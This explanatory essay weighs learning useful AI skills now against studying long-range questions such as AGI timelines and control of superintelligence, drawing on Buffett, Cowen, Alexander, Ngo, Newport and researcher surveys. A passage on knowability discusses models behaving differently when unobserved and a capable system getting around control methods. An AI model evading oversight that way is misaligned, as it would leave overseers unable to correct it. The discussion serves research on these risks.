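# Should attention go to useful AI skills now or to long-range questions about advanced AI?

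## What the disagreement is about

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which AI questions are worth their time. Some hold that a question deserves attention only if its answer matters and someone can find it. On that view, workers, firms and researchers should learn to use and build AI that is useful now, and set aside the question of what far more capable machines might do. Others reply that laws, research and safety preparations take a long time to put in place, so people must choose them before anyone knows the answer.

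A well-known statement of the important-and-knowable rule comes from investing. Warren Buffett told shareholders at the 1998 annual meeting of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company he then ran, that he likes to "think about things that are important and things that are knowable", according to GuruFocus' *What Is Important and What Is Knowable* (2019). He added that he and his partner Charlie Munger did not think about the many important subjects they knew nothing about. They did think hard about how Coca-Cola, Gillette and Disney would look in ten years.

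Buffett's main example was Coca-Cola. He said a share cost $40 when the company went public in 1919 and $19 at the end of that year, after trouble over sugar and bottlers' contracts. An investor with perfect foresight would also have seen the Great Depression, the Second World War and the hydrogen bomb coming, and "could always find a reason to postpone" buying. The important thing was to see that the company would one day sell about a billion eight-ounce drinks a day.

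Buffett plainly did not use "knowable" to mean "soon". He cared about a span of ten years, and the billion drinks a day came almost eighty years after the share sale. His example doesn't depend on ignorance either, since the imagined investor knows the Depression is coming. Dwelling on it leads the investor to do worse, because the right decision was to buy anyway.

Buffett and Munger mostly used the rule to argue against economic and political prediction. In *Warren Buffett's 1994 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett called such forecasts "an expensive distraction" for many investors. When a shareholder asked in 2000 how a strong dollar would affect Coca-Cola and Gillette, Munger answered that he and Buffett had "a willful agnosticism on all kinds of things", which let them concentrate on others, according to GuruFocus' *The Value of 'Willful Agnosticism'*. At the 2025 meeting, Ajit Jain, who oversees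 Berkshire's insurance businesses, called AI a "real game-changer" and said that the company would wait "until the opportunity crystallizes", according to the summary *2025 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting*. Jain's policy is more passive than what most near-term advocates recommend, since they want people to start practising with AI at once.

### Four kinds of question

Investors sometimes draw the rule as a grid. Greg Speicher, in *Focus on What is Knowable and Important* (2015), advises readers to spend their day on what is both important and knowable. Nobody needs much warning against questions that are neither. The temptations, for Speicher, are the important question that nobody can answer and the trivial one that anybody can. With AI questions filled in, and with the control of advanced AI placed where near-term advocates would place it, the grid looks like this:

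| | Knowable | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | Does a current AI model handle a shop's refund requests with fewer errors than its present process? | Will people be able to control AI far more capable than themselves? |
| **Unimportant** | Which of two chatbots leads a public ranking by one point this week? | What name will the best-selling AI model of 2060 have? |

The shop can settle the refund question with a trial of a few weeks. Anyone can look up the ranking in a minute, and it changes nothing for most people. Almost the whole dispute is about the top right-hand cell. Some people deny that the control question belongs there, and whether it does depends on what "knowable" means. Others agree that it belongs there but think a question can be useful even if it can't be answered.

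### Skills, systems and long-range questions

"AI skills" has two meanings, and the advice depends on which one is meant. In discussions of careers and management, it usually means the ability of a person or firm to get valuable work out of existing AI systems. An accountant with this skill knows which parts of a tax return to give to a model, how to describe the job, and where mistakes are likely.

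When the question is what laboratories should build, "useful AI skills" refers to the abilities of the systems. The near-term choice is the economically useful system, which its makers design for, or judge by, the paid work it can do now or within about a year. The rival aim is general intelligence. Advice to laboratories is separate from advice to workers, since an accountant could be right to master today's tools even if laboratories are right to aim well past them.

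Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows how an economically useful system can also bear on larger questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. In testing before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The migrations could give a customer a reason to buy, but the physics results are of more interest to someone trying to judge how far AI will go.

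Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ mainly on how much of that work a system must be able to do and whether only paid work counts, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be predicting different events. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

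As of December 2026, AI can do some intellectual work that no one had managed before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. The leading models also write software, work through long technical projects and help to design their successors.

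It is harder to measure how much AI systems help with AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the effect on messier work remains uncertain.

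Outsiders also see less of this evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

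A long-range question is a question about AI systems well beyond today's. Three examples will recur:

- When will AGI arrive?
- Can people keep control of a superintelligence?
- Who will benefit if machines do most of the work?

An answer to the first question is a timeline, which is best given as a spread of probabilities. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives one with a median of three years, meaning that AGI is as likely to arrive within three years as later. This forecast is based on METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take people. The post estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

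"Long-range" describes how far the systems are beyond present ones, and they may arrive soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. For someone who accepts even a modest chance of that, long-range questions may concern events as soon as next year.

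A single event can raise both near-term and long-range questions. After the Riemann proof, a working mathematician could reasonably wonder whether Claude would help with their current problem. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) instead discussed whether the proof marked the beginning of superintelligence.

### The argument for near-term attention

Advocates of the near-term view seldom write their argument out in full. Set in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

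1. Attention is limited, and what one question gets another loses.
2. Attention to a question pays only by improving a decision.
3. A question improves a decision only if somebody can answer it.
4. Nobody can answer the long-range questions about AI now.
5. So attention should go to near-term, useful skills.

Step 1 is the claim that attention is limited and that every hour spent on one question is taken from the other. The first part could be true without the second. For a worker, the limited time is evenings and weekends; for a government, it includes the time of legislators and officials. Cedric Chin starts from this premise. His *How to Make Sense of AI* (Commoncog, 2026) tells business people to ignore every forecast about AI and read only detailed reports of its use. The computer scientist Andrew Ng is another prominent figure who holds the near-term view.

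Step 2 of the argument adopts a standard for what counts as a return, which excludes curiosity and the comfort of having an opinion. Buffett's Coca-Cola story supports this step most directly, because knowing that a catastrophe was coming would not have helped the investor. A professional forecaster makes a related complaint in *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are beginning to outperform human forecasters, yet greater speed and accuracy "will not make forecasts useful to people who make decisions". The forecaster is concerned with how forecasts reach decision-makers, and proposes remedies. The complaint therefore supports the idea that a correct answer can be useless, but gives no reason to think that answers about advanced AI must be.

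Step 3 moves the argument from usefulness to answerability, and its strength depends on what counts as an answer. Only a settled yes or no counts on a strict reading, but a looser reading also includes probabilities and findings that rule out some possibilities, which makes many more questions answerable. Opponents who say that people must often choose before they know are objecting to the strict reading.

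The fourth step is the only premise specific to AI, and the only one that a new measurement could overturn. A person might accept the first three for every subject and still reject this one. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic make sense only if one can learn something now about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Because the premise includes the word "now", someone might accept it in 2026 and reject it two years later, when better evidence had come in.

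Steps 1 to 4 support taking attention away from long-range questions, but they don't establish where it should go. To conclude that it should go to AI skills, advocates must also assume, usually without saying so, that questions about those skills pass the test. For instance, a worker must be able to find out which skills are worth having, and the answer must hold long enough to justify the effort of learning them.

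### Whose attention

How much a question matters depends on the decision someone faces. The GuruFocus article on Munger's phrase gives the example of next month's exchange rates, which may matter a great deal to a trader but hardly at all to a long-term investor, though neither can predict them. The answer to the question about AI may likewise differ for a worker, a firm, a researcher and a government.

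A worker can try a new tool this week and drop it the next, losing only a few hours. A student choosing a profession has to think further ahead, because someone who begins a long training in 2026 will practise alongside the AI of the 2030s. Firms, too, can run cheap trials, but they also make commitments they cannot easily reverse, such as a building or a ten-year contract. Chin's advice is for people who run businesses, and Chin tells investors that the essay is not for them, since they have to make sense of more.

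Some researchers are employed to study long-range questions, such as how to control AI systems more capable than people. For them the subject is not a distraction from work, though a funder may still ask whether the research can make progress yet. Other researchers choose between improving a product for next year and pursuing a general method that may take ten years.

Governments make rules for everybody, including people who never use AI, and a law can take years to draft, pass and bring into force. Chin tells business readers that they can be effective without an opinion on how AI will affect society or overall employment, but a labour ministry has to form one.

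## What makes a question about AI knowable

Near-term advocates say that nobody can answer the long-range questions about AI. Their opponents often reply that people can at least estimate the answers. Both may be right, because "knowable" has at least three senses:

- People can settle the question now, by looking up the answer, running a test or finding a proof.
- People can forecast it, meaning that they can give it a probability of a kind that holds up over many such questions. When a good weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten.
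- People can narrow it, by work that rules out some answers or makes them less likely.

Whether AI will speed up a given job this year, such as preparing one firm's monthly accounts, is knowable in every sense. The firm can settle the question by giving a random half of the invoices to clerks who use a model and the rest to clerks who don't, then comparing the hours, including those spent correcting mistakes. Before the trial, a forecaster could base a prediction on how much time similar firms had saved. The result holds only for that model and those clerks, and a better model may overturn it by the summer.

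Nobody can determine yet when AGI will arrive. People can forecast the date, but their forecasts are hard to evaluate because AGI will arrive at most once. The closest check is a forecaster's record on other questions about AI, but skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to an unprecedented event. If people first agree on a definition of AGI, they can narrow the range of possible dates. Each year without AGI rules out a date, and METR's measurements of the tasks that AI models can complete are evidence for or against some later dates.

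It is even harder to know whether people could control a superintelligence. The only direct test is to build one, and if control failed, people might no longer be able to act on the result. Forecasters also have no past cases on which to base an estimate. Researchers can still reduce the uncertainty, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, or by checking whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. If a control method fails on today's models, there is good reason to distrust it on later ones. Success is weaker evidence, because a more capable system might find a way around the method.

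The fourth premise of the near-term argument is that nobody can answer the long-range questions now. This is therefore true if an answer has to settle the question, doubtful if a probability is enough, and false if it is enough to narrow down the possible answers.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for calculating them. Economists call the second Knightian uncertainty.

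*Warren Buffett's 1997 Shareholder Letter* uses a pair of dice to explain how people misjudge rare events. Suppose an insurer collects $1 million a year and must pay $50 million if one throw of the dice that year comes up 12. The chance of a 12 is 1 in 36, so the insurer would pay about $1.39 million a year on average and eventually go broke. It may not notice for a long time, because the chance of ten years without a 12 is (35/36)¹⁰, or about 75%. Anyone can work out these odds for dice, but Buffett wrote that the calculations for great hurricanes and earthquakes are "much fuzzier", and Berkshire could only estimate a range of probabilities.

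Uncertainty is deep when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Hurricane insurers face less of it because they know what kind of event they are insuring against. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2023, gives an example of an incomplete list in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. If someone had been asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023, they would have compared it with the other sciences they could imagine, and would very likely have missed computer science.

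Experts can overlook a possibility even when they have a detailed model. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal. They would have greatly underestimated the odds of a 15-megaton blast if someone had asked them before the test.

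The question about the accounting job is close to one of risk. People agree on the possible answers to when AGI will arrive, which are dates and "never", but not on their probabilities. Whether a superintelligence can be controlled is deeply uncertain, because people dispute the odds and may not have thought of the way control would succeed or fail.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

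In the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case for treating AI's long-range future as unknowable. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a technology as radical as AI. He also suspects that reasoning about AI at length misleads people by making them more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a transformed world would work. He proposes "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

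Cowen thinks long-range questions about AI have no answers yet, but he still wants people to work on them. He supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. His advice to "take the plunge" and keep developing AI also rests on the argument that the stability most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so nobody can carry on as before. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits, and that if America waited, it might get a Chinese version instead.

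Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He took Cowen to be arguing that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander objected to that inference. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody would know what to expect, and that would be no reason to relax. He still thought human survival more likely than not, putting the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33%.

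Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, so the base rate, or past frequency, of such events is about zero. Alexander replied that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier relative of humans and wiped it out about a dozen times, which makes the rate about 100%. This second count is uncertain because some of those earlier species may have evolved into their successors, but Alexander needed it only to show that the base rate depends on what one counts.

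Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities and so has a chance of about 1%. By that reasoning, thinking of more possibilities would lower the estimate even if the danger stayed the same. Alexander also considered the view that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. He recalled doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people, before anyone had studied it.

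Alexander's rule that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50% also leads to a contradiction. It would give a 50% chance each to the statements that AI will kill everyone, that AI will make everyone rich, and that AI will change very little. At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Ignorance alone supports neither a low probability nor a high one, so both sides have to argue from something they know about AI.

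Cowen called Alexander's account a gross misrepresentation, according to the newsletter *AI 6 agents of change*. Alexander had left out the points that AI is coming anyway, that China matters, and that people may be unable to make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. Alexander replied by comparing the situation to climate change, where China's use of coal is a real obstacle to limiting warming but doesn't mean other countries should give up. By this stage the two were arguing more about what people can influence than about what they can know. In March 2026, Cowen was still arguing, in The Free Press, that America's enemies would not slow down if its government did.

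For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* points out that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, yet some of the people building AI systems had predicted it. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* distinguishes a technology's long-run effects from its technical failures. An engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. The printing press is a good comparison for how AI might change politics or religion, but controlling a superintelligence is at least partly an engineering question.

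Cowen himself has been willing to reason roughly about distant dangers. In Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), he wrote that the chance of nuclear weapons being used at the time was low but not zero, and asked readers to imagine similar crises recurring over a few centuries. He gave no figure, but a chance of 0.5% a year, for illustration, would compound to about 63% over two centuries. Cowen could fairly answer that nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and that nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

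### The distance to an unproved theorem

A bolder argument holds that nobody can forecast a discovery. To predict something, people need a model that includes everything important, and they cannot include knowledge that nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper used this argument to conclude that nobody can predict the course of history. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he saw how to do it. Wiles probably knew more about the problem than anyone, but until then he couldn't tell whether the answer was minutes or decades away. On this view, people also cannot know how far away AGI is until someone has built it.

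Wiles's case is imperfect evidence for this because he was deciding whether to carry on, not estimating the odds, and he did carry on. Discoveries also become easier to foresee once the knowledge they require exists. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after the discovery of the neutron, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945. A forecaster in 1839 would have had no chance of predicting them. If AGI mainly needs more engineering, today's forecasters are in a position like Szilard's, but if it needs a discovery as basic as the neutron, they may be in a position like that of the forecaster in 1839.

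If we don't know how long a proof will take, it may also come soon. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and it was wrong to take those years as a sign that the proof was still far off. The theorem argument therefore counts against the confident claim that AGI is decades away as much as against the claim that it is near.

Even someone who knows nothing about the details of a problem can learn a little from how long others have tried to solve it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses a report that tries to apply this reasoning to AGI. The report describes an imaginary person who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

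The report builds on an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it always has. The simplest solution starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). From 1956 to 2021 there were 65 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the following 15 years would be 15/81, or about 19%. The report adapts this method, and its best guess for the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

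The difference between 19% and 8% shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, but neither figure is close to zero. By design, the method leaves out everything people have learned from the AI systems themselves. The figures are a starting point from 2021 and should not be used as a forecast in 2026.

### Stating a belief when the model may be wrong

When someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, a listener may not know whether the figure allows for the speaker's whole way of thinking being mistaken. Ngo says that some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for flaws in the model that they can't identify, which he calls following Knightian norms. A speaker in the first group who says "90%" means that they have looked hard and found very few paths to survival, but a listener in the second group hears a claim to foresee the future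 with great confidence and objects that nobody can do that. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

Ngo thinks the best way to quantify such a belief is with three numbers: X% true, Y% false and Z% Knightian uncertainty. For example, someone asked whether people could control a superintelligence might say 30% yes, 40% no, and 30% that "control" will turn out to be the wrong concept. Ngo would base the last figure on the type of evidence behind the person's model, such as how long they have studied the subject and how many of their predictions have succeeded, because the model's contents can't show how large that figure should be.

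In practice, he would rather people described their models of these questions than gave bare numbers. "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive" invites a listener to ask for the reasons, whatever the listener thinks about forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander similarly reserves some probability for AI arriving after 2045 because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

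Allowing for a faulty model does not always make the outlook better, as one of Ngo's commenters pointed out. The effect depends on what a person would believe without the model. Suppose someone's model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, but they think there is a 30% chance the model is worthless. If they would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without the model, their overall estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%. If they would put it at 50%, their overall estimate is 78%.

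Another commenter doubted that better wording would help much, since Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree about how to reason about AI. Ngo accepted that the disagreement is deep but suspected that it might matter little once people discussed details. He also conceded that Knightian uncertainty often matters little for decisions, because possibilities that nobody can describe give little guidance.

### Fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus

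The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to planning for superintelligence before anyone has shown that it is near. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), he criticised an interview in which Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be deadly but not how anyone would build them. He asked readers to imagine an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thought cloning was close, and would laugh if there was no specific answer.

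Newport believes that after ChatGPT's release, people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed began asking what would happen when it did. They usually say it would come about through recursive self-improvement, starting from an AI slightly smarter than people. Newport thinks this skips the hard part, which is how to build that first AI. He added that the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything much beyond simple demonstrations. That evidence quickly became outdated. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were helping engineers finish large software migrations and speeding up the company's own research. Newport could accept that the evidence has changed and still hold that people should show an event is close before they plan for it.

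Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, rejected the standard itself in the comments on Newport's essay. He agreed that large language models would not lead to superintelligence, and that it would not arrive within five years. But he asked Newport to say plainly whether he thought it was impossible. Byrnes thinks it is possible because human brains run on physical processes, which people could eventually reproduce on chips, copy and run faster. He said it would be overconfident to think superintelligence was possible but almost certainly more than 20 years away, given how much AI had changed since 2005. He thought a 50% chance within 20 years was reasonable, and anything from 20% to 80% defensible. If it might come in that time, he argued, people should plan for it, as they plan for retirement and for the climate of 2100.

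In Byrnes's fuller version of the dinosaur story, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus. Enthusiasts expect success in five years and sceptics in fifteen, while some founders of the field warn that it could end in human extinction. A conference would then have good reason to discuss fences to contain the animal. When another reader objected that nobody had proof that superintelligence would come, Byrnes answered that people move a heater away from curtains without proof that it will start a fire.

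A later commenter challenged this argument by pointing out that mind-reading should also be possible in principle, since brains are physical, but still looks remote. The commenter also noted that enthusiasts had promised self-driving cars and fusion power too early. These are reasons to put the probability below 50%, but hardly to put it close to zero.

Newport's analogy also holds only if a fence can be built quickly. A zoo that needs a month to build one can safely wait until a laboratory has a living embryo. But if learning to control a superintelligence takes longer than building one, waiting until it is close would leave too little time.

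### Who bears the burden of proof

Newport places the burden of proof on the people who give the warning. Cowen did the same in April 2023, when he asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high, and reported that he could find none. In a reply that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution (2023), Ngo granted that safety researchers had written too few formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wrote his own paper to show that power-seeking by AGI is a credible scientific hypothesis. He argued that anyone who found it credible should want more research, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

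People who argue about the burden of proof often disagree about which estimate to start from. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* holds that estimates of the danger should start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct, and that forecasts more than five years ahead are almost useless for policy. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, since no one would be alive to record an extinction. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds instead that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter on that piece replied that there is only a very small chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade.

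Karnofsky treats each of these starting points as a number that evidence can raise or lower. If humanity lasts 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky puts the chance for this century at 15% to 30%, so he needs a good deal of evidence. Part of his evidence is that this century is plainly not a random pick, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history.

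Putting the whole burden of proof on inventors would go too far the other way. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* observes that people can argue that many technologies, including video games, might cause an unforeseen catastrophe. If the mere possibility were enough to block a technology, nobody could try anything new.

Much of this conflict eases if the burden of proof depends on the proposed action. Courts require stronger proof to convict someone of a crime than to award damages. Similarly, a credible hypothesis may be enough to justify a research grant, while a ban on a technology needs a much stronger case. Ngo was asking for investigation, and Noahpinion opposed letting fear stop people from inventing.

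### An investor may decline the bet

According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Cowen has since been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias answered that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip-maker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Those gains support their view of how fast AI would grow, but are little evidence of the danger, since nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

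Investors can follow the important-and-knowable rule because they are free to leave a question alone. In his 1997 letter, Buffett explained this with the example of Ted Williams, a baseball player who divided the strike zone into 77 cells. Williams could bat .400 by swinging only at balls in his best cell, against .230 in his worst. A batter who lets three strikes pass is out, but an investor can keep the money in safe short-term securities until something better comes along. Investors who pass on a company they can't judge lose only the profit it might have brought.

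A government can't opt out of AI in this way. Even if ministers refuse to bet on any forecast and pass no law on superintelligence, a company may build one, and citizens will then live with the result under whatever rules exist. Being exposed to the outcome doesn't make ministers better at predicting it, and a law written for the wrong kind of AI could do harm for years. A government can still follow the rule when waiting does no harm, but otherwise uncertainty isn't enough reason to set a question aside.

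Buffett's own business took on questions that people can't settle. Berkshire sold "super-cat" insurance, which covers other insurers against very large catastrophes, and he told shareholders in a letter that a terrible year was certain to come, though no one knew when. Berkshire had no precise odds, so it worked with a range of probabilities and protected itself in other ways. Its largest possible loss was about $600 million after tax, or about 1% of the company's market value, and it planned to write less business when competition drove prices down. The same letter disclosed $4.6 billion in long-term government bonds that would gain if interest rates fell. Buffett admitted that such a bet on the wider economy is never close to certain, but said Berkshire would make one when it believed the odds were favourable.

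So Buffett counted things he could estimate only roughly as "knowable". But Berkshire's disaster insurance is a limited guide to AI. Hurricanes and earthquakes have a long history, and Berkshire could set a price, cap its loss and turn customers away. A government facing superintelligence has no such history, and no contract limits what its citizens could lose.

In May 2023 Buffett also spoke about AI's effects on the world. Mollman (2023), in *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb*, reports that he told Berkshire's annual meeting he was "a little bit worried" because "we won't be able to un-invent it". He said that America had had very good reason to invent the atomic bomb, and asked whether its release would be good for the next 200 years of the world. Munger, who was also there, was sceptical of the hype about AI. Buffett proposed no policy, and a passing worry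 is not a research programme. But he thought a question about the next 200 years, which nobody can settle, was worth raising with his shareholders, who will live with the effects of AI whether or not Berkshire invests in it.

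## How predictions about AI have fared

People have been predicting AI's future since the 1950s, and many of the dates they named have passed, so we can use their record to test the claim that nobody can answer the long-range questions. Forecasters have done badly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and better at predicting what AI systems will be able to do a year later. A few people who warned about how AI would go wrong described today's failures well before they appeared in leading models.

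### Dates for human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost three decades late. The theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Machines still can't do all the work people can, four decades after Simon's deadline.

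Some early forecasters expected AI to take longer. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most said that human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019). They were right that it was not near, but their answer covered every date from 2022 onwards.

The best-known study of AI forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They examined 257 statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Twenty years is a comfortable distance for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like other people's.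 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed with her. Their study is therefore a reason to distrust dates about twenty years off, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Later researchers asked large groups for probabilities instead of single dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. The groups from AGI conferences gave the earliest dates.

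The largest series of surveys began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They set a higher bar, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years in which the average reached 50%:

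| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between the first two surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the third. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months. Forecasts should already allow for expected progress, so a jump of that size suggests that the new models surprised the forecasters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, which gave a date of 2060. The few respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough for that to be chance.

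Changing the wording of the question shifted survey forecasts more than the seven years of AI progress between 2016 and 2023 did. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years later than every task. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year reached 50% at 34 years. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

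The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, some of which people can now check. In 2016 respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They predicted this would take 27 years, ten years longer than wiring a new house, but AI did it in less than three. The respondents were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed, so a worker or government planning around that order would have prepared for the wrong thing.

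The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, has asked a standing panel a newer version of the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times what a person costs.

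The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. That chance falls to roughly 20% after accounting for the possibility that it doesn't happen. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier used this indirect wording to ask panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. It published the average answer, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

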